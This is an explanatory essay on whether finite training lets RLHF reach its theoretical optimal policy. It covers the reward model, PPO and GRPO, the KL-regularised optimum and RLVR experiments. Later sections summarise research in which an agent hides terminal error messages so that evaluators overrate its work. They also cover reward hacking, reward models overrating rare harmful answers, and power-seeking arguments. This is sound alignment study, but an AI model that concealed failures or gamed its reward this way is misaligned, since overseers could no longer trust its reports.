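# Whether finite compute and training time limit the policies that RLHF can reach

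## How RLHF trains a model and what could limit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly more often. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and it is still a standard stage in training AI assistants. The training has an exact goal, and mathematicians can describe the model that would meet it perfectly, but a real run stops after a finite number of steps. How close it comes to that perfect model matters for AI safety because several well-known arguments about the dangers of trained systems are about a model that meets the goal perfectly.

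A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. Almost every response has a probability above zero, though most of these probabilities are extremely small.

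RLHF starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token in a large amount of text and has often been trained further on instructions and answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the effect of later training by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The purely pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced a ramble of loosely related facts and calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, named George W. Bush and gave his dates in office in two sentences.

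### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method behind InstructGPT, which most later work adapts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, they wrote good responses by hand, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these on roughly 13,000 prompts. In the second, they ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking gathers data efficiently because an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

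Those comparisons train the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two of them gives the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A gap of zero means either response is equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of one means labelers should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Because only the gaps matter, adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

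The third step ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored every response, including those unlike any that contractors had ranked.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some of their labelers and tested them on data from the others, the models predicted the preferred response in about 70% of cases. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only slightly more often, about 73% of the time. The reward models still got many individual comparisons wrong, and they reflected the preferences of a few dozen people. Even so, labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. A finite amount of training with an imperfect reward model had therefore moved the policy a long way in the direction its trainers wanted, though this result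 doesn't show how far it remained from the best possible policy.

### One prompt, one update

During reinforcement learning, the computer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and then raises the probability of those that did better than average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It then repeats these steps with the slightly changed policy. Each sampled and scored response is called a rollout. A run goes through thousands of batches of prompts, sometimes far more.

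Suppose the policy generates four responses to "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics," a prompt that Lambert uses as an illustration, and the reward model scores them 1.8, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3. Subtracting the average score, 0.75, gives advantages of +1.05, +0.15, −0.15 and −1.05, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the policy's typical response to this prompt. Some algorithms also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here also 0.75, which gives +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

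The algorithm then works out, for each response, which small change to the network's weights would make that response more likely, and adds the changes together in proportion to the advantages:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th sampled response, $A_i$ its advantage, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ the weights. A positive advantage pushes a response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The first explanation of opportunity cost gets the largest upward push, the fourth gets the largest downward push, and the middle two have little effect on the update.

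This sum includes only sampled responses. An excellent fifth explanation that the policy could have generated but didn't has no term in the sum, and its probability changes only because the same weights produce every response. If all four responses had received the same score, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

The example leaves out the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model that assigns its own probabilities to the same text. The full training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is called the optimal policy, and it has a one-line formula. The penalty is included because the reward model makes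 errors, and a policy that drifts too far may start reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a fault in the reward without doing the intended task.

InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. Once the probability of a favoured token has risen by a set fraction, commonly around a fifth, PPO stops using that batch to raise it further. PPO also trains an extra network to predict the expected reward at each token, and measures advantages against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network and compares each response with the others in its group, as in the example above. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses to each question.

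Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe PPO as a practical way to approximately solve the objective. The algorithm estimates the direction of improvement from a few samples, takes a small step, and repeats this until the engineers stop training. The policy at that point, called the attained policy, is not guaranteed to be the optimal one.

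### When a program can check the answer

Much of the recent evidence on how far such training can go comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLHF in which a program checks each response, so no reward model is necessary. If the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on a few known cases. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rest of the training loop is the same as in RLHF, and Lambert notes that the models companies train with RLVR still go through a large amount of RLHF. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning of both kinds now takes more computing power on balance than pretraining.

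Researchers studying the limits of training favor RLVR because they can count successes exactly. They can draw a thousand responses from the base model, count the correct ones, train the model, and count again. With a reward model, the results are harder to interpret. If the average score rises, the responses may have improved, or the policy may have found responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers need new human judgements to tell which happened.

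Results do not automatically carry over between RLHF and RLVR. Liu and colleagues locate the main statistical difficulty of RLHF in noisy and conflicting human feedback, and that of RLVR in the rarity of positive signals. If a checker gives 64 wrong answers a score of zero, the algorithm has no signal to learn from. A reward model would almost certainly give those answers 64 different scores, which would provide a direction for the update, though perhaps the wrong one. Lambert observes that many RLVR runs also drop the KL penalty, which changes which policy is optimal. Checkers also measure something narrow, such as whether a sum comes to 77, and cannot assess whether an explanation is kind or clear.

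The boundary is less clear than the two names suggest. *DeepSeekMath* ran its GRPO experiments on mathematics, where answers can be checked, but used a learned reward model trained on labels from a rule that checked the answers. It also mentions that roughly 20% of the labels are wrong in a well-known dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, even though trained people annotated it carefully. When reading an experiment, the source of the reward and how finely it was graded therefore matter more than the subject of the prompts or the name of the algorithm.

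### Four meanings of "reach"

The claim that training can or cannot reach a policy can mean four different things, which people debating the subject easily confuse. A small experiment helps to distinguish them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to train several language models to produce one exact film quotation, the line about life being like a box of chocolates. The basic reward was 1 if the output contained the quotation and 0 if not, with a deduction for length so that rambling would not help.

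A network can represent a policy if some setting of its weights produces the desired probabilities. Whether such a setting exists depends on the network's architecture and size, not on training. One does exist in this case, since reinforcement learning quickly brought models to the maximum reward after Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned them on the quotation itself.

Whether the policy maximises the objective is a separate question that depends only on the objective. If the objective is reward alone, a policy that always outputs only the quotation is optimal. If there is also a heavy KL penalty and the reference policy almost never produces the quotation, the optimal policy may still produce it only occasionally. The rarity of a behaviour after training therefore does not prove that training failed to reach the optimal policy.

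Even with unlimited time, this particular algorithm might never learn to produce the quotation. If the quotation's probability stayed fixed at any value above zero, unlimited sampling would eventually produce it, and the reward could then reinforce it. But training can lower that probability. Suppose a common proverb earned half a point. Training would make the proverb steadily more likely and the quotation steadily rarer, and a run that samples a limited number of responses at each step could settle on the proverb permanently.

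The last meaning concerns whether the run reaches the policy before its budget runs out. Qwen2-7B, one of the base models, produced the quotation in about 3.5% of its responses before training, and learned to produce it reliably after some 40 steps without visible progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed entirely. Clay and colleagues attribute the failure to the low probability of producing the exact sequence by chance. But a response with that probability appears about once in 200 samples, so a longer run or larger batches might well have succeeded. If the probability were one in a billion, a run that drew 64 samples per step would need nearly 16 million steps on average to produce its first success, and neither remedy would be realistic.

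A different reward can change the outcome with the same network. Clay and colleagues also tried a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, based on the number of single-character edits separating the output from the quotation. They found that training with a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can instil behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. This bears fairly directly on RLHF because a reward model's scores are also graded, although nobody designed them to lead step by step towards a chosen response.

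The quotation is harmless, but all four questions also apply to a response that nobody wants, such as a fluent falsehood that the reward model overrates. They also apply to broader patterns of behaviour, which are the subject of the safety arguments. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves theorems about policies that maximise their reward exactly, but its appendix acknowledges that humans and other bounded agents generally cannot compute such policies for arbitrary objectives. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) notes that the theorems do not immediately apply to a trained agent, because it may never learn to optimise its training reward. It then argues that, under certain assumptions, trained agents are still likely to have incentives to seek power.

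Both works concern reinforcement learning in general. Applied to RLHF, the finite-resources objection is that a finite training run can end with a policy quite different from the one that maximises its objective. Facts about the maximising policy therefore may not hold for the model people use.

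## The optimal policy of the RLHF objective

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula, so it is possible to work out what a finite run approximates before asking how good the approximation is. For a single prompt, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ and $r(y)$ is that response's reward, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

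Both sums run over every possible response $y$. The first is the policy's average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Engineers choose the positive number $\beta$, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times likelier incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward each time the policy generates it. For a response that has become a thousand times likelier, the penalty is about 0.69 points.

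A real run averages this objective over many prompts. The derivation assumes the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, so we can solve for one prompt at a time. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and RLVR share this objective, so the formula applies to both, as long as the run keeps the KL penalty.

### Deriving the formula

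The derivation that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give needs little more than the rules of logarithms. Since $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator. It falls short of being one because the denominators for all the responses do not add up to 1, as probabilities must. Their total is the normalising constant,

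$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

and dividing by it produces a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The constant $Z$ depends on the reference policy, the rewards and $\beta$, but not on $\pi$, so changing $\pi$ can raise the objective only by reducing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the highest possible value is $\beta \log Z$ and only $\pi^*$ achieves it. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus and shows that the solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave when $\beta$ is above zero, and a strictly concave function has at most one maximizer.

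Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Human comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every score, but such a constant doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ indicates little about the strength of the penalty unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

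### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy nearly always gives A, sometimes gives B and very rarely gives C, while the reward is highest for C and lowest for A. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in most of their experiments and $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation, so these are realistic values to compare.

| | A | B | C |
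|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| exp(reward/β) at β = 0.1 | 1 | 148.4 | 22,026 |
| Optimal probability at β = 0.1 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |
| exp(reward/β) at β = 0.5 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Optimal probability at β = 0.5 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 0.90, 14.69 and 22.03. Their sum, 37.62, is the normalising constant, and dividing each value by it gives the percentages in the table. C goes from one response in a thousand to more than half of responses. At $\beta = 0.5$, A is still the most likely response, and C appears about six times in a thousand.

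Both optimal policies earn a lower average reward than the policy that always answers C, which would earn 1. That policy would make C a thousand times more likely than it is under the reference policy, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the resulting penalty of 0.69 would reduce its objective value to 0.31. The optimal policy at this $\beta$ earns an average reward of only 0.78 but has an objective value of 0.36.

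A program can find this optimum instantly by listing all three responses, but a training run has to find them by sampling. The probability that a thousand samples from the reference policy never include C is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy that never gives C gives B about 94% of the time and A the rest of the time. Moving from the reference policy to this one would raise the average reward from 0.05 to 0.47, so the run would look successful to anyone who didn't know about C.

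The last equation of the derivation gives the shortfall in the objective for such a policy, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to the optimum. *PoEM* (2026) states this relation for any reward and any policy. Leaving out C lowers the objective by 0.088 here. If the optimum gave C only 1% of the time, leaving it out would lower the objective by about 0.001. A policy can therefore come very close to the maximum objective and still never give a kind of answer that the optimum gives once in a hundred responses, whether that answer is brilliant or dangerous.

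### Why training only approximates the formula

The sum in $Z$ is far too long to compute for real responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token responses, and computing $Z$ would mean running the reference policy and the reward model on each one.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) shows that $Z$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling. But the exponential gives rare, high-scoring responses enormous weight, so the estimate can be far off. In the three-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, the estimate from a thousand samples is about 15.6 if C never appears, about 37.6 if it appears once, and near 60 if it appears twice. The true value is 37.62, so the estimate without C is too low by more than half, and there is no way to tell this from the sample itself.

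Knowing $Z$ would not be enough to generate text from the optimal policy either, because a language model has to choose one token at a time. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal rule for choosing the next token. The rule multiplies each candidate token's reference probability by a factor that depends on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all possible continuations of the response after that token. An opening word that usually leads to low-reward responses should still become much more likely if a few of its continuations score very highly. Following the rule exactly would require summing over all the continuations at every token.

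Reinforcement learning avoids these sums. Because $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, engineers can estimate from samples whether the objective has increased without knowing $Z$. But they cannot tell how much further it could increase, because its maximum is $\beta \log Z$. In practice, PPO and GRPO optimize approximations of this objective, a difference that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges but sets aside.

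Rafailov and colleagues found another way to avoid the constant, which gave their paper its title. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z$ is identical, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other:

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model until the right-hand side predicts which response people preferred. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But it still fits a finite network to a finite set of comparisons in a finite number of steps, so it too only approximates the optimal policy.

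### What the optimal policy can contain

If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, because the reward can only scale the reference probability up or down. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that this rarely applies to language models, whose probabilities are seldom exactly zero. For them, it is more useful to ask how much a small probability can grow.

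When rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability above its reference probability by a factor of at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. This is because the numerator multiplies the reference probability by at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, and the denominator $Z$ is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result larger. With a maximum reward of 1, the limit is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. A response usually gains less than this because others gain as well. For example, C gains a factor of 585 at $\beta = 0.1$ because B takes up much of the probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses the same limit in a lower bound on how many samples training needs. That bound also depends on coverage, which is how readily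 the reference policy samples the best responses.

The ceiling applies no matter how long training lasts. If the reference policy produces a particular proof once in a billion attempts, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces it at most about once in 45,000 attempts. The same limit applies to a particular piece of sabotage that earns full reward.

How tight the ceiling is depends heavily on the source of the reward. A checker that awards 0 or 1 has an $R_{\max}$ of 1. A reward model's scores have no such natural limit, and the ceiling depends on the gap between its lowest and highest scores. If that gap is eight points and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ceiling is $e^{80}$, which is more than $10^{34}$ and excludes very little. The ceiling can also disappear in tasks with many steps and no cap on the total reward. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*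 (2026) gives a simple case in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth a point and the other nothing, until the episode ends at a random time. The optimal policy favours the rewarded action at every step, and the effect multiplies across steps. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks evenly, twenty rewarded actions in a row are about 2,000 times likelier under the optimal policy than under the reference policy, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer.

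Lowering $\beta$ raises the ceiling and moves probability towards the highest reward. In the three-response example, C's probability is 99.6% at $\beta = 0.05$ and approaches 100% as $\beta$ goes to zero. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for tasks where correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. For these tasks, the limiting policy is what you get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer.

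For such tasks Dymetman also gives the optimal policy's success rate. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the optimum succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, if the base model succeeds one time in ten, the optimal policy succeeds 99.96% of the time. If the base model succeeds one time in a million, the optimal policy succeeds only 2.2% of the time, so even training that reached this optimum would produce a model that nearly always fails.

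Setting $\beta$ to zero, as runs without a KL penalty do, differs from letting it shrink because the objective no longer has a unique optimum for training to approach. Every policy that always answers correctly then has the same objective value, including one that repeats the same correct answer every time.

### Limits of the objective and limits of computation

A trained model that gives C 0.6% of the time has reached the optimum if $\beta$ is 0.5 but is far from it if $\beta$ is 0.1. More rollouts could bring the model closer to the optimum at 0.1, but at 0.5 engineers who wanted more of C would have to lower $\beta$ or start from a different reference policy. The same behaviour can therefore result from the objective, which would limit even a perfect optimiser, or from too little computation. Alignment arguments about optimal policies have to account for the KL penalty because it changes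 which policy is optimal, whereas a shortage of rollouts only keeps the trained model from reaching that policy.

A wrong reward is also a limit of the objective. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining the wrong target and failing to approximate the target well, and these two errors can offset each other. Suppose C is a fluent falsehood that the reward model scores too highly. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ then produces C 58.5% of the time, and a run that never samples C is further from the optimum but more truthful.

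The network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. The formula comes from a search over all possible probability distributions, and a network with a fixed architecture can produce only some of them. Dymetman calls the resulting loss the misspecification gap. The optimisation gap, by contrast, arises when training fails to find the best policy the network can represent. Dymetman illustrates the misspecification gap with an example small enough to calculate exactly. The responses are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a checker accepts those whose first and last tokens match. The policy must choose the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

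Dymetman trained this policy with exact gradients over all 27 sequences, so sampling noise did not affect the result. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. An unrestricted optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would have spread its probability over all nine correct sequences, with about half on the six that do not repeat a token. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers, no standard language model can exactly match the base model with its wrong answers removed.

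Shi and colleagues set computational limits aside by assuming that RLHF and DPO have unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. They then ask what happens when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy, or both. With no such restriction, both methods reach the optimal policy. If only the policy network is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that the network can represent, while DPO may settle on a worse one. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO still reaches the optimal policy, but RLHF may not because it maximises an inaccurate reward. When both are too limited, either method can do better.

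Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true standard of harmlessness. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results agreed with the theory when one of the two was weak. This evidence is small-scale, but policies and reward models do differ in size in practice. InstructGPT paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues still expect the policy to be the more common bottleneck, because the optimal next-token rule depends on every possible continuation and can be much more complicated than the reward itself.

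Finite human data falls between the two kinds of limit. Too few comparisons produce a faulty reward model, and the fault becomes part of the objective that reinforcement learning optimizes. More rollouts cannot correct it, but more comparisons might. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can learn this reward from a number of comparisons that grows with $k \log d$, but DPO needs a number that grows with $d$, which can be far larger.

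Much of the theory of RLHF ignores computational limits. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier analyses for inserting an estimated reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ and treating the result as the policy that training produces. They instead analyse the training steps, assuming correct rewards and a policy class that contains the optimum, so any shortfall from the optimum comes from finite steps and finite prompts. For training on randomly sampled prompts, they prove an upper bound on this shortfall with two terms, one shrinking as $T^{-1/8}$ in the number of steps $T$ and the other as $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of prompts $n$. Halving the first term therefore takes 256 times as many steps, and halving the second takes four times as many prompts. The bound is a worst-case guarantee for a simplified model in which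 rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, and actual training may converge much faster.

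## The argument that finite training undercuts claims about optimal policies

The finite-resources objection applies to hopeful claims about optimal policies, such as the idea that a good enough objective has only well-behaved optima. It also applies to warnings, such as the proof that an optimal policy can mislead the people who judge it.

### Alignment at the optimum

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between outer and inner alignment, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. An aligned model is roughly one that behaves as people want. Inner alignment, in his broadest sense of the term, concerns whether the model that training actually produces behaves well by the standard of the objective.

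The phrase "unlimited data" doesn't specify which data. Hubinger argued about this with another researcher in the discussion under John Wentworth's post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Wentworth measured optimality on the training data, while Hubinger meant optimality on all the data the model ever encounters, including after deployment.

In a maze example from the same discussion, an agent earns a reward for reaching the exit. Every exit in training is red, but some later exits are blue. A policy that heads for red objects earns full reward in training. On Wentworth's reading, the objective is not outer aligned, because the red-seeking policy is optimal but fails in later mazes. On Hubinger's reading, performance in the later mazes also counts, so the red-seeking policy is not optimal and the fault lies with the training rather than the objective.

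One commenter replied that even unlimited data of both kinds would not determine the optimal policy, because the proportions matter. A policy that maximises an average will give up some performance on rare inputs to do better on common ones, so a mix with 25% training cases can have a different optimum from a mix with 98%. Hubinger answered that in supervised learning a perfect score requires the right answer to every input, however rare, and that for reinforcement learning he meant the environment the model will actually encounter over its existence. The commenter countered that the same MRI image can come from a patient with cancer or from one without, so no model can be right every time, and the best guess depends on how often each case occurs.

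In theory, the dispute matters less for RLHF than it might seem, because the formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately. An unrestricted policy therefore doesn't have to trade off one prompt against another, and the mix of prompts makes no difference as long as every prompt appears. The mix does matter for a real network, which uses the same weights to answer every prompt. If a prompt never appears in training, the objective does not constrain the response to it.

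### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The hopeful claim needs an objective whose optima are all good. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that RLHF can easily fail to supply one when the people comparing responses cannot see everything the AI did. In their model, the evaluator sees a partial record, forms beliefs about what really happened, and prefers whichever record suggests the better outcome on average. If $s$ is what happened, $O(s)$ the record of it, $B(s' \mid O(s))$ the evaluator's degree of belief that $s'$ happened, and $G$ the true value, then RLHF learns the apparent value

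$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

up to an added constant, provided it has unlimited comparisons and the same events always leave the same record. A policy that is optimal for this learned value makes the record look as good as possible.

Their main example is an AI agent that installs software by running commands in a terminal. The agent can discard any error message from a command by adding a short suffix to it. The evaluator reads only the log. If the package doesn't appear in the log, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

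An example with invented numbers shows how hiding errors can become optimal. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and an untouched system is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

| | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
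|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | −3 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but RLHF favors hiding them because it rewards what looks best to the evaluator. With these numbers, hiding errors stays optimal under RLHF until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a truly optimal policy, it makes the evaluator overestimate results by more and also looks better to the evaluator. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, an agent might print a long log that nobody wants to read, just to prove that an installation worked. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy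 does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two faults.

Their experiments support the theory but don't test what a training run would do. They fitted a reward model to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator, then used value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the optimal policy of a small problem. This procedure doesn't depend on which actions an agent samples. In the error-hiding example, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted. The analysis also leaves out the KL penalty, which in real RLHF limits how much more often the optimal policy can hide errors than the reference policy does.

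### An accurate reward model with a bad optimum

Even when evaluators see everything, a gap remains because the reward model learns from a limited range of responses. In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Lukas Fluri (2025) summarises theorems that he, Leon Lang and others proved about this gap. They measure a policy's performance by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. They ask whether a small average error in the reward model guarantees that its optimal policy has low regret.

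In principle, if the data include every possible action in every situation, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case in the data. If that case makes up a billionth of the data, the average error has to be less than a billionth of the range of the reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that their bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible.

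For any fixed level of error, a rare kind of bad response can break the guarantee. Fluri gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would hardly ever appear in the data, so a reward model could score them far too highly without noticeably raising its average error, and its optimal policy might then give them all the time. Collecting more balanced data doesn't always help. If the tolerated error is 1% and there are a hundred bad policies, no two of which ever do the same thing, at least one of them must account for no more than 1% of the data, whatever data the developers choose.

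The KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee. Fluri and colleagues prove that if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad response, then comparisons of responses sampled from that policy cannot guarantee low regret. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Suppose every ordinary response scores 0 and the reference policy gives a bad response once in a billion attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the bad response half the time if the reward model overrates it by only about 2.1 points.

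Fluri calls this a worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model is enough for a dataset to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that reward model. The theorem also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the reward model, which finite training makes hard to achieve. A response that is too rare for the reward model to learn about is also too rare for reinforcement learning to find easily.

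### The objection in three premises

All these results describe a policy that maximises something exactly. The finite-resources objection applies to any claim of that form:

1. The claim is that policies which maximise the objective have a certain property.
2. A finite training run does not end at a policy that maximises the objective.
3. The property need not hold for policies short of the maximum.

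So the claim does not settle whether the attained policy has the property.

The best-known related argument is in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner had earlier proved theorems about optimal policies as a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Part of the essay discusses convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is. A large reward anywhere raises the values of the situations next to it, then of those next to them, until the values throughout the table direct the agent towards the reward. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained this way would have to travel there and take it.

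Turner argues that the conditions do not hold for real agents because they would require an agent to try everything. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This objection applies better to a robot than to a chatbot, which can write a terrible response in training without harm to itself. But a chatbot still can't try everything, because no training run could sample more than a tiny fraction of the possible responses. In a later comment under the essay, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies a red herring left over from small problems where algorithms could find such policies.

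The essay's main thesis is a separate claim about what trained agents want. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but nothing in its training has made it want the button pressed. The finite-resources objection doesn't depend on this thesis. A policy can earn the maximum reward without having reward as its goal, or pursue reward and still fall well short of the maximum. Turner also limits the thesis to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without building a model of the environment, and says he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, as RLHF does.

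Hubinger replied in a comment under the essay that the point was not new, because *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper he co-wrote, had already said that nobody knew how to produce an agent that really optimises a specified reward. He uses the optimal policy to classify problems, and the objection works only against people who use that policy to predict what a model will do.

### Does a finite run stop short?

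In small problems, finite training may not undercut claims about optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that chooses among five actions with fixed rewards and occasionally tries one at random. The probability that it has tried every action approaches 1 exponentially fast, and after that it picks the best one. Some language-model training runs also reach an optimal policy, such as those in which the model learned to produce the same film quotation every time.

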